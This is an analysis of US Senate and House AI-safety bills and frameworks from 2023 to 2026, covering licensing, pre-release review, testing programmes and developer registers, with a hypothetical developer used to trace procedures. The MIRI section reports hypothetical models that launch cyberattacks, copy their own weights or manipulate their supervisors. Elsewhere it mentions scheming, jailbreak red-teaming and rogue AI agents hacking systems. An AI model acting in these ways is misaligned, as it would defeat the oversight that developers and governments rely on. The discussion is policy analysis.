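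IBM objected that a licensing regime would seriously harm open innovation and could create a form of regulatory capture. It traced this position to its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, in September 2023. The framework did not address open models or small companies, so the senators had no good reply. Kang noted that IBM and Google had already argued against a new oversight office. According to WSHU, Blumenthal still said in December that all the big technology companies strongly supported one. This was an exaggeration, although Microsoft did support one.

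### The bill that never came

The senators told Kang they planned to turn the framework into bills. Blumenthal hoped to have a "detailed legislative proposal" ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy. WSHU reported on 5 December that he was holding off on a bill for the regulatory body until he received input on his plan. At the September 2024 hearing, according to Hendrix's transcript, he still called it a "draft framework" and invited the witnesses to improve it. Harris told him that licensing and registration would serve both people worried about bias and deepfakes and those who feared human extinction.

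Blumenthal and Hawley never introduced a bill to create the framework's licensing body. They had, however, announced a bill on another part of the framework months before publishing it, which would deny AI companies the protection of Section 230, as Techdirt noted. Their closest bill to the licensing proposal was S.2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, which would give the work to the Department of Energy instead of a new agency. Developers of advanced AI would submit information to the department and could not deploy new models until they complied with its requirements, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). In September 2026, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on the bill, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

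## The Romney–Reed–Moran–King plan: from notice and licence to a 90-day review

Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published their framework on 16 April 2024, seven months after Blumenthal and Hawley published theirs. It deals only with the risk that a future AI model would help someone create biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons, and leaves out facial recognition, deepfakes and most other subjects of the earlier plan. The framework is a two-page attachment to a letter to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and the three other leaders of the chamber's AI working group. The senators asked for comments by 17 May, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Jack Reed's office.

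Romney, Reed, Moran and King proposed that developers notify the government before training a frontier model and obtain a licence before releasing it. On 19 December, they and Maggie Hassan introduced S.5616, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which dropped both requirements. Under the bill, a developer would test its own model and send the results to a new office in the Commerce Department, which would have 90 days to decide whether to block the release.

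### The hearing behind the framework

Versions of several of the framework's ideas came up at the hearing that Hassan and Romney held on 19 September 2023. Romney said he was more terrified of AI than hopeful about it, and listed some proposals he had heard for preventing the worst outcomes (transcript, Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Advanced Technology*, 2023). They included a separate federal agency and a trial period in which experts would try to abuse a new model before the public got it. He also mentioned tracking powerful chips, though he did not know whether that was realistic.

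Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, explained why it matters when weapons take less expertise to make. The American biological weapons programme of the Second World War employed about 4,000 people, including more than 500 highly trained scientists, and officials thought a smaller programme could not work. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo completed many of the steps in making biological weapons with only a handful of trained staff, although its attempts failed. Gene editing has since become far cheaper.

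The senators feared that AI would supply much of the remaining expertise. They conceded in their letter that a dedicated person could already find much of the information online, but said the risk became clearer if one tool gathered it for people with no training.

### Hardware, development and deployment

The framework divides oversight into three stages, as Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, had suggested at the hearing. Alstott, who had worked on technology and national security at the White House, argued in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023) that the government needed to oversee the hardware used for AI, the training of models and their release. The senators cited his testimony in their letter.

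At the hardware stage, companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power for AI would report big purchases or heavy use to the oversight body (U.S. Senate, 2024). They would also check who their customers were, especially foreign ones. Larkspur's chip supplier or cloud provider would report its order, and Larkspur itself would file nothing at this stage. Officials could then look for companies that had enough chips to train a frontier model but had never told the government about one. They might still miss a company that bought its chips before the law took effect.

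At the development stage, Larkspur would have to notify the oversight body about its frontier model before starting a training run in March. It would also need safeguards against the four kinds of weapon and enough cybersecurity to prevent anyone from leaking or stealing the model. The senators said developers "could be required" to report on these measures, so they had not decided whether to make the reports compulsory.

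The senators did not explain the purpose of the notice before training. They gave the oversight body no power to stop or delay training, so the notice was not a request for permission. The best clue to its purpose is Alstott's testimony that oversight would require "visibility into the full AI development lifecycle". He wanted an independent risk assessment before training, safety tests at regular intervals during training and a rigorous review before release. Under his proposal, the government could hold back an unsafe model at any of these points. He compared this process to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches.

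With a notice in February, officials would have known when to begin such work on Larkspur's model, but the senators adopted the notice requirement without the risk assessment or the tests during training. The notice would still have given the oversight body months to find specialists for the pre-release evaluation and to check Larkspur's security before there were any weights to steal. The requirement would also have given a statutory basis to a similar duty in President Biden's October 2023 executive order, under which developers had to inform the Commerce Department about their largest models. The senators described that duty in their letter and asked Congress to consider a permanent framework.

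Larkspur would need a licence before deploying the model in October. The licence evaluation would cover only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against the four risks, so a model that defamed people or discriminated against job applicants could still pass. The licence tier would determine how widely Larkspur could share the model. A low-risk model might be licensed for open-source release, while a riskier model might be restricted to vetted customers or limited public use.

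KSL's *Mitt Romney, senators release proposal to limit potential risk of artificial intelligence* compares the tiers to the European Union's AI rules, which they resemble only loosely. The European rules sort uses of AI by risk, whereas the senators wanted to control how far a model could spread. Their approach suits frontier models better, because a developer can't take back weights it has published. The senators did not say how the oversight body would measure a model's risk or whether some models would be too dangerous to license. Like Blumenthal and Hawley, they set no deadline for a decision.

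They also left open who would run the system, and offered Congress four options:

- a new body that coordinates several agencies, modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign takeovers of American companies for risks to national security
- the Commerce Department, which includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the bureau that enforces export controls
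- the Department of Energy, which oversees the national laboratories and has long experience with supercomputers and classified information
- a new agency, because the risks do not fit neatly into any existing agency's work

Whichever option Congress chose, the staff would include AI scientists and experts in biological, chemical, nuclear and computer security, some of them on loan from other agencies.

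The framework came at a poor time. Schumer's group published its own AI road map in May 2024, which, together with its accompanying material, mentioned existential risk only once, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). IBM was still lobbying against licensing and wanted courts to hold developers and users liable for harm instead. Romney told Roll Call in June that his proposal was unlikely to pass that year "because we move as slow as molasses", particularly before an election.

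### What S.5616 would have required

The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would require the Secretary of Commerce to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office within the Commerce Department no later than 180 days after enactment. A Senate-confirmed under secretary with national security experience would run it. The office would work with eight named agencies and bureaus, each of which would lend it at least one employee for a year or more. The bill thus combines the Commerce option with some of the shared expertise of the CFIUS option.

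The bill lets the under secretary hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules on appointment and pay, which would have helped the office compete with AI companies for staff. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) describes a team of 50 technical experts, but the bill does not guarantee one, and the office could have opened with far fewer.

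The under secretary would have a year from enactment to establish reporting procedures for developers, data centres, chip sellers and cloud companies, including ways to protect their trade secrets. Within the same year, the under secretary would issue standards for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to see what dangerous outputs it can produce. Developers would have to apply these standards during development and training, including when choosing and processing training data, and then report how they had done so. They would also have to follow cybersecurity standards for protecting model weights, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would write or select, with no set deadline.

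The office would also design an evaluation that developers would have to run on their own models before release. The sponsors call it a "take-home test" (Office of Senator Maggie Hassan, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). It would compare the model with a baseline of how well a person could create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat without a frontier model.

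Suppose biology graduates can complete two of ten steps towards a pathogen with a search engine, and six with Larkspur's model. The test should detect the difference of four steps. Whether four is too many would depend on a scoring guide that the office would write and send to Congress. The result would also depend on whom the office chose for the baseline, because a virologist would gain less from the model than a graduate. Read literally, the baseline excludes help from any frontier model, so Larkspur could not defend its model on the grounds that a rival had already released an equally dangerous one.

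Before release, Larkspur would send the office a written notice with its test results. The under secretary could then choose whether to review the model. Reviewers would score the results, decide whether Larkspur had done enough to prevent dangerous outputs, and check that it had followed the rest of the act. They could demand any other materials they considered necessary. They would have to finish within 90 days of the under secretary accepting the notice, and Larkspur would learn the result within five more days.

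The under secretary could prohibit the release only after a review, and only on finding that the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. A late report could lead to a fine but would not justify a prohibition. The under secretary would have to explain any prohibition, and Larkspur could then submit new material and request another review. The under secretary would have to conduct that review, give it priority and meet a new 90-day limit.

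Larkspur could also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who would have 90 days to confirm or change the decision. Both routes would stay within the department that issued the prohibition. The sponsors proposed no independent tribunal, so a developer that still disagreed would have to sue under the general law on federal agencies.

### Penalties and money

A person who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. Anyone who broke any provision of the act or a regulation under it could be fined up to $1 million a day. The prison sentence applies to only one offence, although FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* presents both as penalties for developers that do not comply with the legislation. The clause on fines does not require a knowing violation, although the Center for AI Policy describes the penalties as applying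 to "known violations".

Under these penalties, a developer that expected to fail the review and could afford the fines would face less personal risk by hiding its model than by submitting it and then defying a prohibition. If Larkspur released its model without testing it or telling the office, it could be fined up to $100 million after 100 days, but nobody would go to prison, because the under secretary would never have prohibited the model. The under secretary could not easily prohibit it afterwards, since a first review can begin only when the office receives a notice. The attorney general would have to ask a federal court to make Larkspur comply.

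The sponsors proposed authorizing $50 million for the office but did not specify whether that was for one year or several. An authorization sets how much Congress may spend, but providing the money requires a separate appropriations law.

### Data centres and customer checks

Anyone who owned a data centre capable of 10^20 operations a second would have had to report its location and the owner's name. At full speed, such a data centre could reach the 10^26 threshold in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs fall well short of full speed and would take longer, but a company could clearly still train a frontier model there. The reports would not have shown officials who was using the data centres or when.

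Cloud companies and sellers of advanced chips would have to follow know-your-customer standards, similar to banks' identity checks, for foreign customers. They would collect the customer's name, internet address where applicable, beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control a company), and the place where the customer would use the product. They would also have to identify and report potential customers or transactions that might threaten national security, and tell the office how they were following the standards.

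This is narrower than the framework's hardware stage, under which suppliers would have reported all large purchases, including those by American companies. A foreign group could also avoid the checks by setting up a company in Delaware and ordering the chips through it, because the bill treats any company organized under US law as a US person. Asking about beneficial owners would reveal the arrangement, but the bill requires the seller to ask only when the customer is foreign.

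### What changed between April and December

| Subject | Framework, April 2024 | S.5616, December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large purchases and rentals of computing power | Suppliers report them and vet customers | Suppliers check foreign customers and report suspicious ones | Narrowed |
| Data centres | No separate duty on owners | Owners report name and location | Added |
| Notice before training | Required | No such duty | Dropped |
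| Safeguards and cybersecurity during development | Required; reports possible | Required under federal standards; reports compulsory | Kept and strengthened |
| Evaluation before release | Required; who runs it left open | Office designs it, developer runs it | Kept |
| Permission to release | Licence from the oversight body | Written notice, optional review and a power to prohibit | Licence dropped |
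| Limits on how widely a model may spread | Tiers of licence | No tiers | Dropped |
| Risks covered | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear | The same four and radiological | Slightly widened |
| Oversight body | Four options | New office in the Commerce Department | Settled |
| Penalties | None named | Fines and prison | Added |

Because the plan no longer requires notice before training, Larkspur could start training in March and first tell the office about the model when it filed for release. The office might find out earlier from Larkspur's red-teaming report, but the sponsors did not set a deadline for that report. It may not even be required during training, because the sponsors' definition of a frontier model covers only models accessible to users in the United States, and nobody outside the company can use a model that is still in training.

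Dropping the licence affects the office's choices as well as the developer's. Under the framework, the oversight body could have let Larkspur serve vetted hospitals and laboratories while keeping the weights private. S.5616 lets the under secretary prohibit a release but has no clause on attaching conditions to one. Officials could probably get a similar result by explaining their concerns and reviewing a more limited release, but that would take another 90 days if they had already prohibited the model.

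The sponsors did not publicly explain why they made these changes. Moran said only that they had received feedback from the technology industry, the government and others, according to the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan. IBM had objected to licensing, but that is weak evidence that IBM persuaded the sponsors, and it doesn't explain why they dropped the notice requirement, which was a much lighter burden.

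### The "presumption of approval"

Senator Maggie Hassan's office promised that the bill would "ensure a presumption of approval" so that developers would not face unnecessary roadblocks. The Center for AI Policy and FedScoop both repeated the phrase, which does not appear in the bill. It could mean that a developer may go ahead if the reviewing office does nothing, or that the reviewing office must decide in the developer's favour when the evidence is unclear.

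The bill lets a developer release a model if the office does nothing. Section 5 lets the under secretary review a model and then prohibit it. Section 8 requires the developer to run the evaluation and send notice with the findings, but sets no interval between notice and release. Section 9 makes it illegal to release a model that the under secretary has already prohibited. None of these sections forbids release while a review is pending. FedScoop describes the 90 days as a window that developers would have to give the office, but the deadline in the bill applies only to the office.

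Section 8 allows the Secretary of Commerce to set timelines for its requirements, so a regulation could make developers wait by requiring notice at least 90 days before release. A developer that broke this rule would risk the daily fine. It is less clear that the Secretary could forbid release until an overdue review had ended, since that would go beyond setting a filing deadline. The sponsors may have expected a regulation that made developers wait, but they did not require one.

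The under secretary must determine that the risks are insufficiently mitigated, but the sponsors set no standard of proof and did not specify whether developers should get the benefit of the doubt when the evidence is unclear. They compared the evaluations to CFIUS, under whose statute the president needs "credible evidence" to block a transaction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*. S.5616 lacks even that test. Depending on how cautious the under secretary is, they could prohibit every model with ambiguous results or decline to review any models.

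S.5616 therefore created a pre-deployment review, not a licence. Developers would not need approval at all, so "presumption of approval" understates their freedom in one respect.

### From notice to day 90

Suppose S.5616 had become law, the office had finished its evaluation, and the Secretary had set no timelines. Larkspur, a developer, finishes training a model that it plans to release on 12 October. It sends the office its notice and test results on 1 July. The office asks for a missing file and accepts the notice on 8 July, which starts the 90-day review. The bill does not define acceptance, so a slow office could delay the start by asking for more files.

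Day 90 is 5 October. Larkspur may hear nothing before then, because the under secretary must report the result of a review but need not tell the developer that one has begun. If there is no review, Larkspur gets no letter and releases the model as planned. If reviewers finish on 5 October and are satisfied, Larkspur hears from them by 10 October, two days before its launch.

If the under secretary prohibits the release instead, Larkspur must also be notified by 10 October. It strengthens its safeguards and requests another review on 20 October, which the office must finish by 17 January. If the release is prohibited again, Larkspur learns by 22 January and appeals to the Secretary that day. The Secretary has until about 22 April to decide, when the model is more than nine months old and rivals have probably overtaken it. Larkspur could have saved several months by appealing in October, but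 the Secretary might not have wanted to overrule the office on a technical question.

The office might also miss the 5 October deadline. The sponsors neither provided for automatic approval nor barred a late prohibition. Courts often let an agency act after a deadline if Congress has set no consequence for missing it, so a prohibition in November might well stand. Larkspur could launch without waiting for a decision, but the government might soon ban the product.

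Suppose Larkspur releases the model on 1 August, while the review is still under way. It has run the test and sent the notice, so it has broken no rule. If Larkspur runs the model on its own computers and the under secretary prohibits it in October, Larkspur would probably have to cut off its customers, because the bill's definition of deployment includes providing access. If Larkspur published the weights in August, the prohibition would come too late to stop people who already had copies. The framework's tiered licence would have prevented this by requiring Larkspur to get permission before publishing.

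The Center for AI Policy argued that the bill would greatly improve security while barely slowing innovation, if at all. It is hard to see how both could be true. If developers can release models during a review, the bill delays them little but gives weak protection against dangerous open-weight models. A regulation that makes them wait would give better protection but delay each release by up to three months. That delay might be reasonable for a model that could help start a pandemic.

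The office would also need to work quickly. Under another proposal, CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* argues that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. The under secretary in S.5616 could block models, but would need enough experts to do so in time.

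### MIRI and the risk of losing control

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the risks of smarter-than-human AI, called the framework an excellent first step. But MIRI (2024) objected that the senators had addressed only misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm. They had left out loss of control, in which a model acts in ways its developer did not intend, even when its users are careful and well-meaning.

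MIRI gave the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which had threatened users in 2023. The harm was minor, but Microsoft had neither intended nor expected it. A more capable model might launch a cyberattack to get resources, copy its own weights to another computer or manipulate the people supervising it. It might do these things during training or internal use, before any review of a planned release. MIRI therefore wanted developers to test for such behaviour from training onward.

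MIRI admitted that these tests would be difficult. To test for misuse, experts can choose a dangerous task and see whether a person can complete it with the model's help. To test for loss of control, evaluators have to discover everything the model can do, and nobody had a reliable method for this. The difficulty is a fair reason not to make a particular test compulsory yet. MIRI thought it was a reason to do more research before models became more capable.

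S.5616 did not adopt MIRI's main recommendation and would have made it harder to carry out later. The bill would have allowed the under secretary to require evaluations only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. Even if researchers had developed a good test of whether a model would deceive its supervisors, the office could not have required developers to use it for that purpose. MacKenzie, in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, describes the bill as a safeguard against both "misuse and misalignment", but the bill does not mention misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

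The two kinds of risk overlap somewhat. A model that attacked computer networks on its own would pose a cyber risk, so the office could probably have asked developers to test for that. But the evaluation's baseline is what a person could do without the model, which makes it poorly suited to measuring what a model might do on its own. Otherwise, the closest the sponsors came to addressing loss of control was a study of unforeseen risks from advanced AI, which the under secretary would have to send to Congress every two years, starting within three years of enactment.

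The sponsors did more to meet some of MIRI's other recommendations. Red-teaming would happen during development as well as before release, though only for the same five risks. The security standards would protect weights from thieves, and MIRI expected such measures to help at first against a model that tried to copy itself. MIRI also warned that anyone with a model's weights can quickly and cheaply undo training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. The office could have taken this into account when scoring models that a developer planned to publish, but the sponsors did not require it to.

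MIRI wanted the regulator to be able to change the compute threshold quickly. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model at the 10^26 threshold two years later with one-eighth of the compute, and would not be covered. The bill requires the Secretary of Commerce to recommend any changes to Congress at least every two years, but Congress would have to pass another law to adopt them.

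MIRI also asked for external safety and security audits so that AI companies would not be evaluating themselves. Under S.5616, the developer would test the model, and government reviewers would assess the results if the under secretary chose to open a review. The reviewers could ask for more material, and the office could set up ways to verify the developer's cybersecurity, but the bill does not require anyone outside the company to test the model.

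## The 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill: compulsory testing before release

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S.2938 on 29 September 2025, two years after they published their licensing framework. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would make developers of frontier models take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and bar them from releasing a model if they did not. The senators now wanted the department to test models and then advise Congress on permanent rules, rather than a licence requirement from the start. Testing first is consistent with Amodei's warning in 2023 that, without better ways to measure AI, any approval would be a rubber stamp.

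### What developers would have to do

The bill covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Each developer of such a system must participate in the programme and, when the Secretary of Energy asks, hand over whatever material the programme needs, including the model's weights. Nobody may deploy a covered system without complying with both duties.

Anyone who breaks these rules must pay at least $1 million a day, which was the most a developer could pay under S.5616. If Larkspur sends the department a file ten days late, even by accident, it owes at least $10 million, because the sponsors did not require intent or let anyone reduce the fine. They also did not specify whether the department or a court would impose it.

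At the bill's minimum rate, a full year of violations would cost a company $365 million. That is less than half a day's revenue for Google's parent company, Alphabet, which took in about $350 billion in 2024. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* argues that the fine would hurt even the largest companies and probably stop them from treating it as a business cost, which is doubtful at the minimum rate. But the bill sets no maximum, so the fine could be much higher.

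### The testing programme

The department, which the Romney group had listed as a possible home for AI oversight, would have 90 days from enactment to start the programme. The bill provides no new funding, according to *Review* (2025), a Chemical Facility Security News blog post. The department would have to staff and fund the tests from its existing budget, at least at first.

Some of the testing would be classified. Red teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers would try to jailbreak each model (bypass its safety rules), using methods at least as strong as those the department expects in the real world. Where feasible, independent assessors would also test the models. Each developer would get a formal report on the risks and safety measures the department had evaluated.

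The tests would estimate how likely a model is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming, in which a model deceives the people who design or operate it. It also covers serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition and labour markets. The list is much broader than the five weapons-related risks in S.5616 and includes loss of control, which MIRI had wanted the Romney group to address.

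Some of these categories would be hard to test. The bill's definition of loss of control includes any case in which a system "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators". Read literally, that includes a chatbot that answers in English after its operator has told it to use French, so the staff would need to separate trivial errors from dangerous ones. Effects on labour markets would be even harder to test. A red team can find out before release whether a model will help with a cyberattack, but job losses depend on how thousands of employers use the model after release.

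### Taking part without passing

Larkspur would have to take part in the tests, but the sponsors set no pass mark and gave the department no power to prohibit a release because of the results. The department would develop containment and mitigation measures, but only as recommendations.

Suppose the August tests show that Larkspur's model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and the department reports this to Larkspur. Because Larkspur has cooperated fully and handed over everything the department asked for, S.2938 would let it release the model in October without fixing the problem. S.5616 would have given the government weaker evidence, because Larkspur would have run the test itself, but more power to act on it, because the under secretary could have prohibited the release.

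Some press reports described the bill as stronger than it is. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that developers could not deploy a model until it met the bill's "required safety criteria", but the bill contains no such criteria. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) described it as requiring "testing and approval before deployment". Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* more accurately reported that developers could not deploy until they complied with the programme's requirements, which concern the developer's conduct rather than the safety of its model.

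The bill does not define "participate", so the department might still try to treat the participation requirement as a requirement for approval. Officials could reasonably decide that a developer has participated only when it has completed every test. They would have more trouble arguing that the developer must also adopt their recommendations, since the programme's stated purpose is to give Congress evidence for future regulation.

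### If testing is slow

The bill sets no deadline for finishing a test. Suppose Larkspur submits its model in August and answers every request, but the department does not expect to finish testing until 15 December. Larkspur could release the model on 12 October and argue that it is already participating. If a court later decided that participation meant completing the tests, Larkspur would owe at least $64 million for the 64 days before testing ended, so a cautious company would wait until the tests were complete.

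Officials could also delay a release by asking for more material, because Larkspur would be out of compliance until it answered. They may ask only for material "necessary to carry out the program". Larkspur could therefore challenge an excessive request in court, but the bill provides no quicker appeal.

Under the bill, no official could reject a model for being dangerous, but an official could delay a release for months by keeping a test open. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", according to Reason. That overstates the text, but the possible delay supports his concern. The sponsors could have addressed much of that concern by letting developers release a model if the department missed a deadline.

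The bill also has smaller problems of timing. It sets no effective date for developers' duties, so they would normally apply from enactment, up to 90 days before the programme existed. Read literally, the bill would put every company already selling a covered model in breach of the law in the meantime. The programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it, but the ban on releasing models without taking part has no end date. A court would probably not enforce a duty to join a programme that had closed.

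### Finding the developers

Unlike the 2023 framework, S.2938 would not create a register. Developers would not have to give notice before training or releasing a model, and data centres and chip sellers would have no reporting duties. The duty to participate in the testing programme arguably requires developers to come forward on their own, but the bill does not specify when or how. The Department of Energy could probably set up a sign-up procedure under its general powers.

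The department would easily find companies such as OpenAI and Google, which announce their main models. It could have more trouble finding out whether a lesser-known company had crossed the threshold, because developers often keep their training compute secret. The bill requires only covered developers to answer the department's questions, so a company that claimed to be just below the threshold could refuse to provide the records that would prove it wrong.

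Models that a company uses only internally would be harder to find. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) objects that the bill does not require disclosure before training or internal use. Disclosure is not automatic at those stages, but the department can request material without waiting for a planned release, so it could ask about an internal model if it knew that one existed. It is less clear whether it could do so during training, because the bill's definition of a developer includes someone taking steps to start a training run, but its definition of a covered system refers to one that "was trained" above the threshold. A short registration form and a notice before training would solve much of this problem without giving the department any power to block a model.

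### Licensing as a question for later

Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight. The word "licensing" appears only once in the U.S. Senate text, in a list of what the plan must recommend, alongside standards, certification procedures and oversight structures. Read literally, the list would require even a secretary who opposed licensing to recommend some licensing requirements, though MIRI describes licensing as something the plan "can include". Congress would have to pass another law to put any of the plan into effect.

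The plan would also propose ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing continuously, and to keep the rules up to date as algorithms become more efficient. It would advise on whether the permanent system needed a new agency or more money. The secretary would update the plan every year. If the programme started on day 90, the department would have only 270 days to test models, analyse the results and write the first version.

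The programme would also have to prepare for artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines as AI that can pursue broad goals on its own for long periods, match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that escape human control. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the programme would develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". This clause would not let the department take over a company. Reason called it ominous, while MIRI took it as a sign that the senators were serious about superintelligence.

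### Arguments for and against

Blumenthal said that companies had rushed unsafe products to market, often without basic testing, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office. Hawley said the bill would leave Congress and the American people better informed about the risks. The bill would inform Congress more than the public, because the department would send its test reports to developers and its plan to Congress, and would not have to publish either. The bill also leaves out the public database that the senators had proposed in their 2023 framework.

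ARI supported the bill. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* reports that its president, Brad Carson, argued that Congress needed to take oversight seriously if Silicon Valley was right that AI could surpass human intelligence. MIRI liked the precedent of compulsory evaluation and thought it would make the United States more credible in international negotiations. MIRI also wanted the permanent plan to cover superintelligence projects abroad, since American tests would not make those safer.

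Daniel Ho of Stanford University has argued that testing before release is important but that the government also needs reports of what goes wrong afterwards. Biometric Update notes that the bill has no standing system for such reports. The department would use the bill's definition of an adverse AI incident to decide what to test for, but a developer whose released model caused such an incident would have to report it only if the department asked. The omission is surprising because the senators had included incident reporting in their 2023 framework.

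Reason argued that the bill would divert developers' time and money from keeping America ahead in AI to making their tools safer, but it gave no estimate of the cost. Few companies train models above the threshold, and the leading ones already test theirs, so an open-ended delay would probably cost them more than the tests. Chemical Facility Security News called the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would be certain to grow into active regulation. The sponsors did want permanent oversight, but Congress would need to pass a second law to create it, so that outcome was not certain.

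The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, where neither sponsor had a seat. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who chaired one of the committee's subcommittees, became a cosponsor in March 2026. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), her support might be enough to get the bill considered, though the AI industry's opposition might still stop it. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a bill-tracking page, lists no action after the referral.

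When Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote in September 2026, they wrote that swarms of rogue AI agents had recently hacked into public websites and systems and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", Solender reported. Better testing might prevent some such attacks, but the attacks are also a reason to require incident reports, which the bill still did not do.

### The copy in Senator Blackburn's draft

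In 2026 Blackburn also put the bill's main provisions into a much larger draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The Authors Guild called it a discussion draft in a statement quoted by Blackburn's office in *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*. Title VI of the draft (U.S. Senate, *Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos*) repeats S.2938's duties, penalties and programme almost word for word. It keeps the same section headings, the minimum fine of $1 million a day, and the limits of 90 days, 360 days and seven years. It also has the same gaps, with no pass mark, no deadline for testing and no duty to file first.

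Blackburn replaced the bill's definition of artificial intelligence with one from an existing law, which makes little difference because the compute threshold decides which models are covered. She also left out the opening section on the programme's purposes. This could matter in court, because Larkspur would lose some of its best evidence that the programme exists to inform Congress, not to approve models.

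The draft has 16 other titles, on subjects from children's online safety to copyright, including a registry for foreign AI developers. One title provides for voluntary standards and evaluation tools and has a section on CAISI, so a developer might deal with voluntary tests at the Commerce Department and compulsory ones at the Department of Energy. The draft also has a section on preemption, which S.2938 lacks. S.2938 would let states keep any AI laws that don't conflict with it.

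## The FRONTIER Act: a public register of companies

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, would require larger frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The statement would describe the company and its owners but not list its models, and the Under Secretary could not refuse it. The Under Secretary would publish a list of the companies that had filed. Under S.2938, by contrast, the Department of Energy would have to find frontier developers itself.

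### The filing rule

The rule in section 4(k) applies to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model above the 10^26 threshold and also meet revenue and AI spending tests. Under the bill text on LegiScan, such a company must have a current statement on file and have paid a fee before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. The word "operate" extends the requirement to models that a company uses only internally.

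The ban starts one year after enactment or 90 days after the company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The 90 days run only from the first time a company qualifies, so a company that stopped qualifying and later qualified again would need a current statement immediately.

A company's statement gives its names, addresses, main owners and three contacts, and lasts for a year at most. The company must renew it sooner if any of this information changes materially or if a frontier model changes hands, and the renewal is due by the date of the change. Suppose an investor raises its stake in Larkspur, a private company, from 4% to 6% on a Friday, so that Larkspur must now name it as an owner. If Larkspur files on Monday, it will have been in breach over the weekend. By contrast, the bill gives developers 30 days to explain a major change to their safety policies.

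The Under Secretary must charge fees that cover the cost of running the register. The bill does not specify the fee amounts or how to divide the cost among the companies. The fees are not meant to cover the Under Secretary's other work, such as reviewing incident reports and licensing assessors, and the bill authorizes no money for that work.

The act also sets no deadline for the Under Secretary to produce the form, though it allows 180 days to issue several other rules. If the form were not ready after a year, the law would forbid companies to operate without a document they had no way to file. A court would probably not penalize them for that, but a deadline would avoid the problem.

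### Companies, not models

Anyone could check the published list to see whether Larkspur had filed, but the list would not show how many models Larkspur has, whether it is training another or when it plans to release one. The list would leave out contact details, but the sponsors did not make clear whether it would include the owners.

Once Larkspur has a current statement, it can train and release any number of models without reporting them. If it sold a model, it would have to renew its statement by the date of the sale, but it might have nothing to change, because the statement never mentioned the model. Unless Larkspur had to give a reason for renewing, officials might not learn that the model had a new owner. A buyer that only ran the model, and had never trained a frontier model itself, would not have to file.

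The bill gives officials no procedure for judging a statement, no grounds for refusing it and no power to suspend or revoke it. They could presumably send back a form with the owners' names missing. But if Larkspur filed a complete and accurate form, they could not reject it even if the company's latest model helped people make pathogens. Section 4(k) therefore does not create a licence, although a large developer could not lawfully operate without registering. Under the 2023 Blumenthal–Hawley framework, Larkspur could have filed everything on time and still not received a licence.

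### $10,000 a day or $1 million

A company that operates without a current statement, files false information or pays its fee late would owe $10,000 for each day of noncompliance. The US attorney general could sue to collect the money, as could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive reports under the act.

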